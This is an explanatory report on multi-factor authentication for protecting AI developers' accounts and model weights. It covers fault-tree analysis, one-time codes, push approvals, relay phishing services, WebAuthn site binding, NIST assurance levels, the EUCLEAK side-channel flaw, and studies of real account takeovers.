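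An attacker who can run programs inside the identity provider doesn't need to steal the key. In August 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Entra ID, its cloud identity service, that allowed this over a network without any login. According to Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (2026), attackers reportedly used the flaw, and Microsoft has since fixed it. Microsoft did not disclose who the attackers were, whom they affected or what they did. In SC Media's *Microsoft patches flaw in Entra ID identity software*, one security executive said an attacker with this access could issue tokens and act with credentials that look entirely legitimate, though nobody has published evidence that this happened. OpenAI authenticates staff through Microsoft's identity system, but Microsoft has not named any affected customers.

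An intrusion at an identity provider doesn't always have such serious effects. Cybernews' *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* covers a separate incident from November 2026, in which attackers reached a service that monitors connections to Entra ID. They could see organizations' names and administrators' email addresses, which would help with phishing. Microsoft said the flaw exposed no passwords, tokens or valid keys, so attackers would still have had to defeat each customer's authentication factors.

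### One decision by the user

When a caller claims to be from the IT department, every factor that an employee can read aloud or approve depends on one decision, whether to believe the caller. More factors of this sort give the employee more chances to become suspicious, but Retool's employee became suspicious and still read out the code.

Attackers now use this method routinely. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes a campaign that used phone calls and fake login pages with the victim company's branding. The callers obtained single sign-on credentials and then enrolled their own devices in the victims' multi-factor systems, as the Retool attacker had done. An enrolled device keeps working until someone removes it, long after a stolen code would have expired. Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026) dates the first incidents to January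 2026 and reports that the attackers took both passwords and codes.

The method was still in use in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* summarizes Okta's research on a group whose fake pages captured a username and password and then asked for a one-time code or a push approval. Okta found that the group's software could not get past phishing-resistant authentication, in which the protocol itself prevents an impostor site from obtaining usable proof of identity. The callers were presumably just as convincing to employees who used it, but those employees had no code to give away. Okta has a stake in this conclusion because it sells such products, but Retool drew the same conclusion from its own breach.

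### Drawing a fault tree

A company can use a fault tree to look for its own common causes. An auditor starts with the outcome to prevent and asks what could cause it, noting whether any one cause is enough or all of them must happen. The auditor then does the same for each cause, stopping at events that need no further explanation, called basic events.

Suppose a researcher keeps a password manager and a code app on one phone. Her laptop is logged in to both, and a single cloud account backs them up. Her company's systems ask for a password and a code. The basic events might be:

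- **L**: malware controls the laptop.
- **F**: a thief has the phone and can unlock it.
- **G**: an attacker gets into the cloud account.
- **D**: the researcher enters her password and code on a fake page.
- **B**: the password leaks alone, for example from another site where she used it.
- **S**: the code secret leaks alone, from the server or a supplier.
- **I**: an attacker controls the identity provider or its signing key.

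The tree then looks like this:

```
Attacker logs in as the researcher
└── ANY of:
    ├── I
    └── BOTH of:
        ├── Attacker has the password:   any of L, F, G, D, B
        └── Attacker has a working code: any of L, F, G, D, S
```

To find the cut sets, the auditor pairs each of the five ways to get the password with each of the five ways to get a code, which gives 25 combinations, and then adds I. Most of the combinations are redundant. For example, nobody needs both L and F, because L is enough. Deleting every combination that contains a smaller one leaves six minimal cut sets:

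{L}, {F}, {G}, {D}, {I}, {B, S}

Only {B, S} requires the attacker to defeat the two factors separately. Each of the other five consists of a single event.

Now suppose the company replaces the code app with a small device that displays codes, has no backup and doesn't connect to the phone or laptop. This adds a basic event, T, in which a thief takes the device. The password branch stays the same, but an attacker can now get a working code through L, D, T or S. L remains because the researcher still types the code into her laptop, where malware can read it or steal the session token after she logs in.

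| | Code app on the phone | Separate code device |
|---|---|---|
| One event is enough | {L}, {F}, {G}, {D}, {I} | {L}, {D}, {I} |
| Two events are needed | {B, S} | {B, S}, {B, T}, {F, S}, {F, T}, {G, S}, {G, T} |

The number of minimal cut sets rises from six to nine, even though the login is now safer because stealing the phone or breaking into the cloud account is no longer enough. The auditor should therefore look at the smallest sets, and at how hard each event is to bring about, before counting the sets.

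The new list also depends on how the researcher behaves. {F, T} requires two thefts only if she keeps the phone and the device apart. If both are in her bag, a thief who steals the bag gets both and needs only a way to unlock the phone. G also has causes of its own. If the cloud account allows recovery by text message, control of her phone number would have been enough to defeat the original design, so {phone number} belongs on the original list.

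An auditor who checks published lists of attacks is less likely to overlook an event. *Characteristics and Main Threats about Multi-Factor Authentication* (Bezerra, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 named attacks from the research literature, including theft of the verifier's records, duplicate authenticators and malicious phone apps. But it has no specific entry for the theft of an identity provider's signing key, which is how Storm-0558 got in. Incident reports and a diagram of everything the login depends on are also useful sources. This example also omits help-desk resets, which would add at least one more single event.

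### When shared components remain

No company will eliminate every single-event cut set, because the researcher has to use some computer and something has to decide whether her login succeeded. If {L} and {I} will always be on the list, the exercise might seem to show only that the login can fail, which was already known.

But the list is useful for deciding what to buy. Suppose a vendor offers to add a fingerprint check to the researcher's code app on the phone. This makes F harder, but L, G, D and I still work as before. Moving the codes to a separate device removes two single events. Replacing that device with a security key that responds only to the genuine site would also remove {D}.

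The events that remain also differ in difficulty. A lone criminal can set up a fake login page, while stealing a large cloud provider's signing key has so far looked more like the work of a state. A company that plans only for criminals might reasonably accept the risk of {I} and work on {D}. One that expects state operations against its model weights also has to address {I}, and would want a check at the weight storage that doesn't rely on the identity provider's tokens.

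Sometimes it is better to keep a shared component. A company may be able to guard one identity provider better than 20 separate login systems, each with its own administrators and forgotten accounts. In the common-cause formula, sharing is worthwhile if the shared event is less likely than the separate failures it replaces. The company can also limit the damage from a shared event it can't eliminate. A separate key for each customer would not have stopped Storm-0558 from stealing one, but the stolen key would have opened far fewer mailboxes.

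A designer can put an event on the list without knowing how it would happen. Microsoft could not explain how its signing key was stolen, but years earlier a designer could have listed "someone else has the signing key" and seen that this would give access to every consumer account for as long as the key remained valid.

The list goes out of date, often without any decision by the security team. This happened at Retool when Google added a backup feature to an app and one employee turned it on. The company's login policy hadn't changed, and a review of it would have found nothing wrong. An auditor would have had to check where the app kept its secrets, and check again after the app was updated.

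## One-time codes and push approvals

The intruder at Retool generated valid codes from secrets that had been copied to an employee's backup. Stealing a secret like this is one way to spoof a verifier, which means getting it to accept false evidence of identity. Even if the code is correct, the evidence is false because someone other than the account's owner is logging in.

An attacker can obtain a response that the verifier will accept in four ways:

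| Attack | What the attacker does | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Submits likely values without seeing any genuine evidence | More possible values and fewer attempts |
| Replay | Records the evidence from one login and submits it again later | Evidence that works once or expires quickly |
| Relay | Passes the victim's genuine evidence to the real verifier while it is still valid | Evidence that works only in the victim's own connection to the genuine site |
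| Theft of the underlying secret | Copies whatever generates the evidence, then produces more at will | Secrets that few systems hold and that never leave the device |

A password is vulnerable to all four attacks. The user submits the same string every time, so an attacker who records it can reuse it, and the string is also the underlying secret. One-time codes prevent replay and make guessing much harder, but they do little to stop relay.

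### How an app calculates a code

Code apps commonly follow two published specifications. *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) describes a code calculated from a secret and a counter that goes up by one each time the user requests one. *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011) replaces the counter with the time. This matters for security because a counter-based code that the user generates but never submits can stay valid until her next successful login, while a time-based code expires whether or not she uses it.

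At enrollment, the app and the server receive the same random secret, *K*. The 2005 specification requires at least 128 bits and recommends 160, which is far too many to guess. To produce a code, the app does the following:

1. It takes the number of seconds since the start of 1970, divides by 30 and rounds down. The result, *T*, is the time step. At second 59, *T* is 1, and at second 60 it becomes 2.
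2. It feeds *K* and *T* into a keyed hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The standard version, HMAC-SHA-1, produces 20 bytes.
3. It shortens the output to something a person can type. The last four bits of the output give a number from 0 to 15, and the app takes four bytes starting at that position. It ignores the first bit of these, reads the rest as a whole number and keeps the last six decimal digits.

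In the 2005 specification's worked example, the last byte is 5a in hexadecimal, so its last four bits are a, or 10 in decimal. The four bytes starting at position 10, counting from zero, are 50 ef 7f 19. In decimal, they are 1,357,872,921, and the code is the last six digits, 872921.

The server does the same calculation and compares the results. M'Raihi and colleagues concluded that watching many successful logins gives someone no significant advantage over random guessing when predicting new codes. But the server needs its own copy of *K*, which gives a thief another place to steal it from.

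The server also has to allow for slow typing and slow networks. The 2011 specification recommends accepting codes from at most one earlier time step, so a code works for up to a minute after it first appears. The server must reject a second use of the same code. NIST's 2025 authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, also require single use and allow a time-based code to last up to two minutes before the next one replaces it.

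### Codes by text message or phone call

When a code is sent by text message or automated call, the server picks it at random rather than computing it with a keyed hash. The server sends the code to the phone number on the account and waits for the user to type it into the login page. NIST requires the code to have at least six digits and gives the user up to 10 minutes to enter it. Neither the phone nor the server stores a long-term secret that a thief could copy, but the code is evidence of the user's identity only if the phone company delivers it to the right person.

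SIM swapping exploits this. Once an attacker has taken over a researcher's number, the login server sends its codes to the attacker, who then needs only the researcher's password to log in. Porting the number to a different phone company has the same effect. The employer's account record still shows the correct number, so anyone checking it would find nothing wrong. The researcher's phone normally loses service, but she may not notice at night, and the attacker needs only a few minutes. A code app is immune to this attack because its secret is stored on the device and is not tied to the number.

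NIST advises verifiers to look for signs of a recent SIM change or port before sending a code. It classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", the only kind of authenticator with that status in the 2025 guidelines. An organization may still use them if it accepts the risk, offers users an unrestricted alternative, warns them about the risks, covers the extra risk in its assessment, and plans for when NIST withdraws permission. NIST keeps the option because some government services for the public still need it. That reason hardly applies to an AI developer, which can give every employee a better authenticator.

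NIST bans sending codes by email because a password may be all that protects the mailbox, and an attacker might intercept or reroute the message.

### Why a short lifetime stops replay but not relay

A correct code shows that somebody recently had access to the secret or the message, but not where that person typed the code. The calculation uses only *K* and *T*, so the app produces the same six digits whether the researcher is on her employer's login page or an imitation. A texted code is a random number, so it contains no information about the site either.

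In a replay attack, the attacker records a code and uses it later. A code found in yesterday's log file has expired, and the server would reject a second use anyway. In a relay attack, a fake page passes the victim's password and code to the real site as soon as the victim enters them. The code is still fresh and has not been used on the real site, so neither expiry nor the single-use rule stops the attacker.

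Shortening the code's lifetime further would not stop relay attacks. Suppose honest users take 5 to 25 seconds to read and type a code, and relaying it adds one second. A 25-second limit would admit every honest user and nearly every relayed code. A 10-second limit would lock out most honest users, yet a relay would still succeed against anyone who types the code in under nine seconds. The delay from relaying is small compared with the variation among users, so no time limit separates relayed codes from honest ones well.

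NIST doesn't count an authenticator as phishing-resistant if the user types its output by hand, because typing doesn't tie the code to a particular session. An attacker who successfully relays a code also gets a session that outlasts it. At the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST recommends a new login after 24 hours, or after an hour of inactivity, so a code valid for a minute could give an attacker up to a day's access.

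### The odds of guessing six digits

M'Raihi and colleagues approximate an attacker's chance of guessing a code as

P(success) = *s* × *v* / 10^*d*

where *s* is the number of codes the server would accept at that moment, *v* is the number of attempts and *d* is the number of digits. NIST requires the verifier to disable an authenticator after at most 100 consecutive failures and lets organizations set a lower limit.

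| Digits | Codes accepted at once | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 500,000 |

These odds apply to one run of attempts on one account by an attacker who already has the password. Someone with the passwords to 10,000 accounts could make 100 guesses at each and expect to get into about two of them.

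The limit applies only to consecutive failures, and NIST advises verifiers to disregard earlier failures once the real user logs in. If a researcher logs in daily, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins without reaching the limit. That adds up to 24,750 guesses over 250 working days. If the verifier accepts two codes at any given time, the chance that at least one guess succeeds is about 5%. With a limit of five, the attacker gets four guesses a day and the chance falls to about 0.2%. But a low limit makes it easier to lock the researcher out on purpose, and every lockout sends her to account recovery.

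A company that reads its logs should notice this attack long before it succeeds. Dozens of wrong codes after a correct password suggest that somebody has stolen the password, and changing the password ends the attempt.

### Push prompts and the Uber breach

A push approval replaces the code with a notification on the user's phone. In the simplest version, she taps "approve" and the login goes ahead. There is no code to guess, but anyone who has her password can trigger the notification.

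Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes an attack that got past push approval. The attacker probably bought a contractor's Uber password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed it. The attacker then tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request.

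The attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions on tools including Google's office software and Slack. Uber reported that the attacker downloaded some Slack messages and accessed or downloaded data from an invoicing tool. Uber said it had found no changes to its code and no access to the systems that run its apps. It published this account within days of the intrusion, while still investigating, so the account may be incomplete.

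Uber's own system sent the request to the contractor and applied the answer to the attacker's login, so the attacker didn't have to copy or pass along any evidence. As in a relay attack, a genuine response from the legitimate user opens a session for the attacker, but the attacker doesn't need a fake website.

The method works through repetition. If a user has a 1% chance of approving any given unwanted prompt, an attacker who sends five prompts succeeds about 5% of the time, and one who sends a hundred succeeds about 63% of the time. These illustrative figures assume that each prompt is independent, but real users may become more likely to give in as the interruptions continue. NIST recommends limiting the number of prompts since the last successful login. A rejected prompt is also a useful warning, because it normally means that someone else has entered the correct password.

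#### What number matching repairs

With number matching, the login page shows a number that the user has to type into the app on her phone. If she hasn't tried to log in, she has no number to type, so she can't approve the request by reflex or just to stop the prompts. An attacker who starts the login can see the number but has to get it to her before she can approve the request.

NIST no longer accepts push-approval designs that show the same number on both screens and ask the user to confirm the match, because people approve without comparing. It also rejects designs in which the user picks the number from a short list. With three choices, a user who taps at random will pick the correct one a third of the time. NIST requires a secret of at least six digits, so a two-digit number would not qualify.

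Number matching, like an ordinary one-time code, doesn't stop a relay through a fake login page. The attacker starts a login at the real site, receives a number and displays it on the fake page, where the victim expects to see one. The victim types it into the real app and approves the attacker's session. An attacker can also tell the victim the number over the phone.

### Where NIST allows codes

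NIST's three authenticator assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3, set out which authenticators an organization may accept, depending on how much confidence it needs in a login.

| Level | Use of codes | Phishing resistance |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | A code can be enough by itself | Not required |
| AAL2 | Allowed with a second factor, such as a password | Recommended, and users must have the option |
| AAL3 | Not accepted as one of the required factors | Required |

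A developer could meet AAL2 while offering security keys to all its researchers but letting most of them keep using passwords and app codes. An attacker who needs only one researcher's login would look for someone who still used the codes. The AAL3 rule is a better fit for accounts that can reach model weights.

### Relay phishing as a service

Relay attacks once took some technical skill, but criminals can now rent the software. One such service, Tycoon 2FA, used imitation login pages to capture passwords and codes in real time. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), by mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked, with more than 30 million emails in a single month. Microsoft links it to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. In March 2026, Microsoft seized 330 of the service's domains under a court order, while police in six European countries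 took related action.

CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the service survived Microsoft's takedown operation. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that Tycoon2FA's message volume fell by 15% in March, 22% in April and 74% in May. By June it was down to 1.2 million messages, compared with a monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025, and no single service had replaced Tycoon2FA at that scale. Microsoft is assessing its own operation, but it also sees a large share of the world's business email.

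Most of these messages fail. The service sent about 90 million in the second half of 2025 alone, so even if all 96,000 estimated victims dated from those six months, there was roughly one victim for every 900 messages. The true rate is probably lower, unless many victims went uncounted. Mass mailings can be profitable at that rate, but it is a poor guide to how often a carefully researched message to one engineer would succeed.

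Other services have appeared since. The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) reports that 48% of the email addresses one campaign targeted were "potentially compromised", with more than 9,000 potential session thefts. That rate is so far above Tycoon 2FA's apparent yield that it should be treated with caution, since a potential compromise may not be a completed login.

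Some attackers no longer need a fake login page. Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes software that requests a device code from Microsoft. Such a code normally lets a user sign in on one device by using another. The victim enters the code on Microsoft's real website and signs in there, and the attacker collects the resulting access tokens. Checking the web address, the usual advice against phishing, would not reveal the attack.

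### What codes still do well

Most attacks on accounts are much cruder than this. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* cites Microsoft's finding that more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* lists the methods as brute force (trying many passwords) and password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts).

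Codes work well against both. The attacker's program may find the right password, but no victim is typing in a code for it to relay, so it has to guess the code. A full run of attempts has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding. The password and the code are close to statistically independent against this attacker, but they lose that independence when a fake login page asks for both.

Codes from an app or a small device are also practical because they work with any computer, need no software on it, and don't depend on a phone signal. A company that uses only passwords would gain a lot by adding app codes now, even if it plans to issue security keys next year.

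However, the 97% figure counts attempts, not successful break-ins or the damage they do. A program can try a common password on thousands of accounts in minutes, so crude attacks would dominate the count even if they rarely worked. Once a company requires codes everywhere, most of those attempts fail, and its remaining break-ins will probably come from the other 3%. An attacker who wants one developer's model weights has good reason to start with the methods in that 3%.

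Multi-factor authentication is also hard to apply everywhere. Help Net Security notes that many organizations leave gaps in their coverage, particularly for the service accounts that programs use. Much of the activity on a training cluster comes from such accounts, and when a program starts a job overnight, nobody is there to read a code off a phone.

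## Cryptographic keys bound to the genuine site

Unlike a one-time code, which is the same wherever the user types it, a security key's response depends on the address of the site that requested it. A response collected by a fake page is therefore useless at the real site. Most security keys tie responses to the site through WebAuthn, a web standard that lets a site ask the browser for a cryptographic login. WebAuthn is part of a set of specifications called FIDO2, which also covers how the browser communicates with the key. A phone or laptop can hold the same kind of login credential, which most companies then call a passkey.

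### Registration and login

The method relies on key pairs. The private key produces signatures and the public key checks them, but nobody can use the public key to produce a signature. Suppose a researcher's employer has its login page at login.example.com. To register her security key there:

1. The server sends the browser a random challenge, an identifier for her account and the site's name. The name can be the page's own hostname or a parent domain, such as example.com.
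2. The browser checks that the page's address falls under that name. A page on another domain cannot register a key for example.com.
3. The researcher touches the security key, which generates a new key pair for this account at this site.
4. The security key returns the public key and a credential ID, a label for finding the key pair later. If the company asks for it, the security key also returns an attestation, a signed statement about its make and model.
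5. The server stores the public key and credential ID with her account.

The private key stays in the device, so a thief who copies the server's records gets only public keys. The same theft from a server that checks app codes would yield the secrets used to generate the codes. Each site also gets its own key pair, so breaking into one site doesn't help an attacker at another.

When she logs in later:

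1. The server sends a new challenge. NIST requires at least 64 bits and doesn't allow deliberate reuse.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page that made the request. The page cannot alter this address.
3. The browser checks the site's name against the address again, then passes the name and a hash of the record to the security key. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes.
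4. The security key looks for a key pair that belongs to that name. Once the researcher has touched it, it signs the hash together with some data of its own: a hash of the site's name, whether she touched the key, whether she entered a PIN or used a fingerprint, and a count of signatures.
5. The server checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the address and name are its own, that the touch and PIN entries satisfy its policy, and that the signature is valid under the stored public key. It can also check the count. If the count goes backward, somebody may have copied the private key.

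### Where a relayed login fails

Suppose the researcher follows a link to a fake page at examp1e-login.com. The attacker's software opens the real login page, receives a genuine challenge and forwards it to the fake page. The fake page then needs a signature from her browser, which it can request under either the real site's name or its own.

If the fake site requests a signature under the name example.com, the browser refuses at step 3 because the page's address doesn't match. If it uses its own name, the security key finds no key pair to sign with at step 4. If the attacker had persuaded the user to register her security key at the fake site beforehand, the signature would come from a different key pair and the record would contain the wrong address, so the real server would reject it at step 5. Correcting the address in the record would change the hash and make the signature invalid.

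None of this depends on whether the researcher believes that the page is genuine.

The protection depends on the company's domain names. If the site's name is example.com, the browser will allow a request from any page under that domain, including an abandoned test site that an attacker has taken over. The server can still reject the request at step 5, but only if it accepts no address other than the exact address of the login page. A company that chooses a broad name so that one key works for many services therefore needs a short list of accepted addresses.

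### NIST's definition of phishing resistance

NIST defines phishing resistance as a protocol's ability to keep authentication secrets and valid responses from an impostor verifier "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". The definition applies however the user reached the impostor, whether through an email or a search result.

NIST recognizes two ways to bind a login response to the genuine site. WebAuthn uses verifier name binding, which ties the response to the site's verified name. Channel binding ties it to one encrypted connection. For example, when a US government employee logs in with a smart card, the card signs messages unique to the connection between the employee's computer and the server.

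Channel binding stops an attack that WebAuthn's checks miss. An attacker might trick a certificate authority, one of the organizations that vouch for websites' names, into issuing a certificate for login.example.com. If the attacker can also redirect the researcher's traffic, the attacker's site will have the correct name and a valid certificate. WebAuthn's checks will pass, and the attacker can relay her signature. With channel binding, her signature also covers the identifier of her connection to the attacker. The attacker's connection to the real server has a different identifier, so the server rejects the signature.

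NIST considers channel binding more secure for this reason but accepts both methods. Getting a false certificate and redirecting traffic is much harder than renting a phishing kit, so name binding is probably enough against ordinary criminals. A developer that expects attacks by states has reason to add channel binding for the few administrators who can access model weights.

### Assurance levels and keys that cannot leave the hardware

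Although phishing resistance is mandatory for everyone only at AAL3, NIST makes federal agencies require it of their own staff, contractors and partners at AAL2 as well. The three assurance levels differ in other ways too:

| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the user controls the account's authenticators | Basic | High | Very high |
| Factors | One | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
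| Resistance to replay | Not required | Required | Required |
| A deliberate act by the user at each login | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Private keys that can be exported | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Longest time before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |

A private key is non-exportable if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it, and software on the computer can neither read it nor reprogram the hardware to release it. The hardware can be a separate security key or a protected chip inside a laptop or phone. AAL3 also requires public-key cryptography, so that a break-in at the verifier doesn't expose users' secrets, a protection SecurID customers lacked in 2011.

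NIST recommends but does not require that AAL3 authenticators resist side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret from physical traces such as timing or power use. A product can therefore meet AAL3 without this resistance.

#### On an infected computer

A non-exportable key limits what malware on the researcher's laptop can steal, but the malware can still use the key while it is plugged in. It could wait until she logs in to something, then replace her challenge with the attacker's, so that her touch approves the attacker's login. Most security keys have no screen, so she can't see which login she is approving. Requiring a touch prevents malware from using the key while she is away, but it doesn't show that she meant to approve a particular login.

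*An Extensive Formal Analysis of Multi-factor Authentication Protocols* (Jacomme and Kremer, 2021) uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to compare versions of Google's two-step login with U2F, the predecessor of FIDO2. Bezerra and colleagues list the threats in their model, which include stolen passwords, control of the network, compromised platforms and human behavior. Jacomme and Kremer allow for several kinds of malware, including on the user's computer, and test each protocol against combinations of threats.

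This is more realistic than a proof that covers only an attacker on the network. But the formal result applies only to the model, which has to specify what the malware can read and control. The model also describes the protocol rather than any particular product, so the analysis would not reveal a faulty chip. In the fault tree for the researcher's login, the infected laptop remains a single-event cut set, {L}, even with a security key.

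### Passkeys that synchronize through a cloud account

Some authenticators copy their private keys to a cloud service, which then copies them to the user's other devices. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* calls this cloning and sets rules for it, with extra rules for federal agencies. NIST excludes these authenticators from AAL3 because their keys must be exportable to be synchronized.

A synchronized passkey resists a fake login page as well as a hardware key does, since the browser and server make the same checks. The two differ in how somebody could steal the private key:

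| Event | Key fixed in hardware | Synchronized passkey |
|---|---|---|
| The user visits a fake login page | The login fails | The login fails |
| An attacker takes over the user's cloud account | The private key isn't there | The attacker may obtain the private key, depending on how the service protects it |
| Malware runs on one of the user's devices | It can use the key but not copy it | It may be able to copy the key, depending on where the device stores it |
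| The user loses the device | She needs a second registered key | She restores the passkey on a new device |
| The user wants to give a colleague access | She has to hand over the device | Some services let her share a copy |

The second row describes Retool's problem with backed-up code secrets. A passkey would still have helped there, because the attack began with a fake page. But if the cloud account itself requires only a password and a code, an attacker can phish it and may then obtain passkeys that a fake page could not have captured directly.

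For the general public, synchronization is probably worth this risk. People often lose their phones, and someone who loses her only key has to go through account recovery, which uses weaker checks. An AI developer gains less from synchronization because it can issue two hardware keys to each researcher and store the spare. It can also use attestation to accept only approved key models at registration. Without that check, a researcher may register a synchronized passkey from a personal account without realizing that access to the training cluster now depends on that account's security.

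### One device, two factors

A security key that needs a PIN counts as two factors under NIST's rules, but the server receives only one signature, which covers the device's statement that the user entered the PIN correctly. Anyone who has the private key can sign that statement without knowing the PIN, whereas an attacker facing a password and a separate code would need to steal both.

The PIN does protect against an ordinary thief. NIST requires at least four characters, recommends six, and allows at most ten wrong entries in a row before the device disables itself. With ten guesses, a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. The PIN can be this short because each guess has to go through the device. A fake page might trick the researcher into revealing her PIN, but an attacker can't use it without the device.

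Both protections rely on the same chip, which keeps the private key secret and checks the PIN. An attacker who can extract the private key can sign a false statement that the user entered the PIN, and the server cannot distinguish it from a real one.

#### The EUCLEAK flaw

In 2024, Thomas Roche and others at the security company NinjaLab showed that this was possible for several popular devices. They called the flaw EUCLEAK. It was in a cryptographic library by the chipmaker Infineon, in the code for a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number *k*, used only once. The second half of the signature is

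*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is the hash of the message, *r* is the first half of the signature and *d* is the private key, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed large number. The server knows *h*, *r* and *s*. Anyone who also learns *k* can solve for the private key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

The chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed information about *k*, because one step of the calculation took longer for some values of *k* than for others. The WebAuthn protocol and the mathematics of ECDSA were both sound. NinjaLab wrote that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. A certificate from an independent laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of security than a buyer might assume.

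An attacker would need the device in hand and measuring equipment close to the chip. Ars Technica put the cost of the equipment at about $11,000 and said the attack also requires considerable expertise in electronics and cryptography. That cost is slightly more than the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation but a small expense for an OC3 operation. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in late 2024, so people other than those who discovered the flaw have the skill to carry it out.

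Whether the attacker also needs the PIN depends on a setting, according to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024). Yubico makes the widely used YubiKey. The attacker has to observe the device making signatures. If the credential's protection policy always requires a PIN or fingerprint, the device won't sign without one. Under a looser policy, the device also signs for anyone who supplies the credential ID, and the site's login page sends the credential ID to the browser when it asks for the key. What the attacker has to know therefore depends on what the page asks for first:

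| Design of the login | What the attacker needs besides the device and the equipment |
|---|---|
| Strict policy: every signature requires the PIN or fingerprint | The PIN or fingerprint |
| Looser policy, and the site asks for username and password before the key | The username and password, or the PIN or fingerprint |
| Looser policy, and the site asks only for a username before the key | The username |

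In the last row, one chip flaw defeats both factors, since usernames are rarely secret. In the first row, the PIN still gives some protection, but a worse flaw that exposed the chip's memory directly could defeat it too. The chip never holds a password that the server checks, so a chip flaw wouldn't reveal it. NIST also accepts a security key plus a separate password at AAL3. A thief would then need to steal the device and learn the password, usually by quite different means. The user has one more thing to remember, and someone may phish the password, but the password alone doesn't open the account.

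Yubico rated the flaw as moderate and advised customers to keep hold of their keys and cancel lost ones promptly. It also noted that frequent logins help people notice a missing key sooner. This advice helps against a thief who keeps the key, but less against someone who copies it overnight and puts it back. The NinjaLab demonstration involved opening the device's casing, so returning it unnoticed would take some skill.

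Yubico does not let anyone update its keys' firmware, because an update mechanism could itself introduce vulnerabilities. Keys with firmware older than version 5.7, released in May 2024, therefore remain permanently vulnerable, and Yubico offered no replacement program. A developer can identify these keys by their firmware version and replace those held by people with access to model weights.

The flaw also affected attestation, because an attacker who recovered an attestation key could build a counterfeit device that passes as a genuine YubiKey at registration. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports the same flaw in its iShield Key 1 series. When two administrators must approve an action together, their keys may contain the same chip even if they come from different manufacturers. A company that wants the keys to fail independently has to ask both manufacturers whose chip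 and cryptographic library they use.

EUCLEAK is a poor reason to go back to codes. Yubico and the researchers who found the flaw both recommend that people continue to use FIDO keys. Yubico sells these keys, but the difference in scale between the attacks supports the advice. An attacker can send a fake login page to thousands of people at once, but has to steal security keys one at a time to copy them.

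### Results from real accounts

Google and Microsoft have both measured how well extra factors protect accounts. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. It compared 14 kinds of challenge that Google uses to ask for further evidence when a login looks suspicious. Challenges that relied on a device the user held blocked every automated attempt and over 94% of phishing attempts. Questions that tested the user's knowledge blocked as few as 10% of phishing attempts.

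According to Google's summary of the research, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. People who choose to use only security keys are probably more careful than most, so their caution may explain some of that success. The challenges also hindered legitimate users, 52% of whom failed to sign in at the first attempt, although 97% got in within a short time.

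In the Microsoft study of business accounts, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) used manual reviews of sampled accounts with suspicious activity to estimate how often attackers had gained control. Multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The remaining risk was nearly twice as high when the attacker probably already had the password (1.44% against 0.78%). Dedicated apps reduced the risk more than text messages did.

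The study was observational, and companies that turn on multi-factor authentication may also have better security in other ways, which would inflate the effect. Its main result covers extra factors in general, so it provides little evidence about security keys in particular. In both studies, most of the attackers were probably criminals going after large numbers of accounts. If a state agency had attacked a handful of those accounts and succeeded every time, the percentages would hardly have changed. The studies are therefore good evidence that extra factors stop common attacks, but almost no evidence about whether they would stop a determined attack on one AI developer.

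#### Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent employees of the technology companies Twilio and Cloudflare similar text messages that linked to imitations of each company's login page. Twilio wrote in its incident report that some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to get into internal systems. The attackers accessed data belonging to 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. They also got into 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes, and registered additional devices to them.

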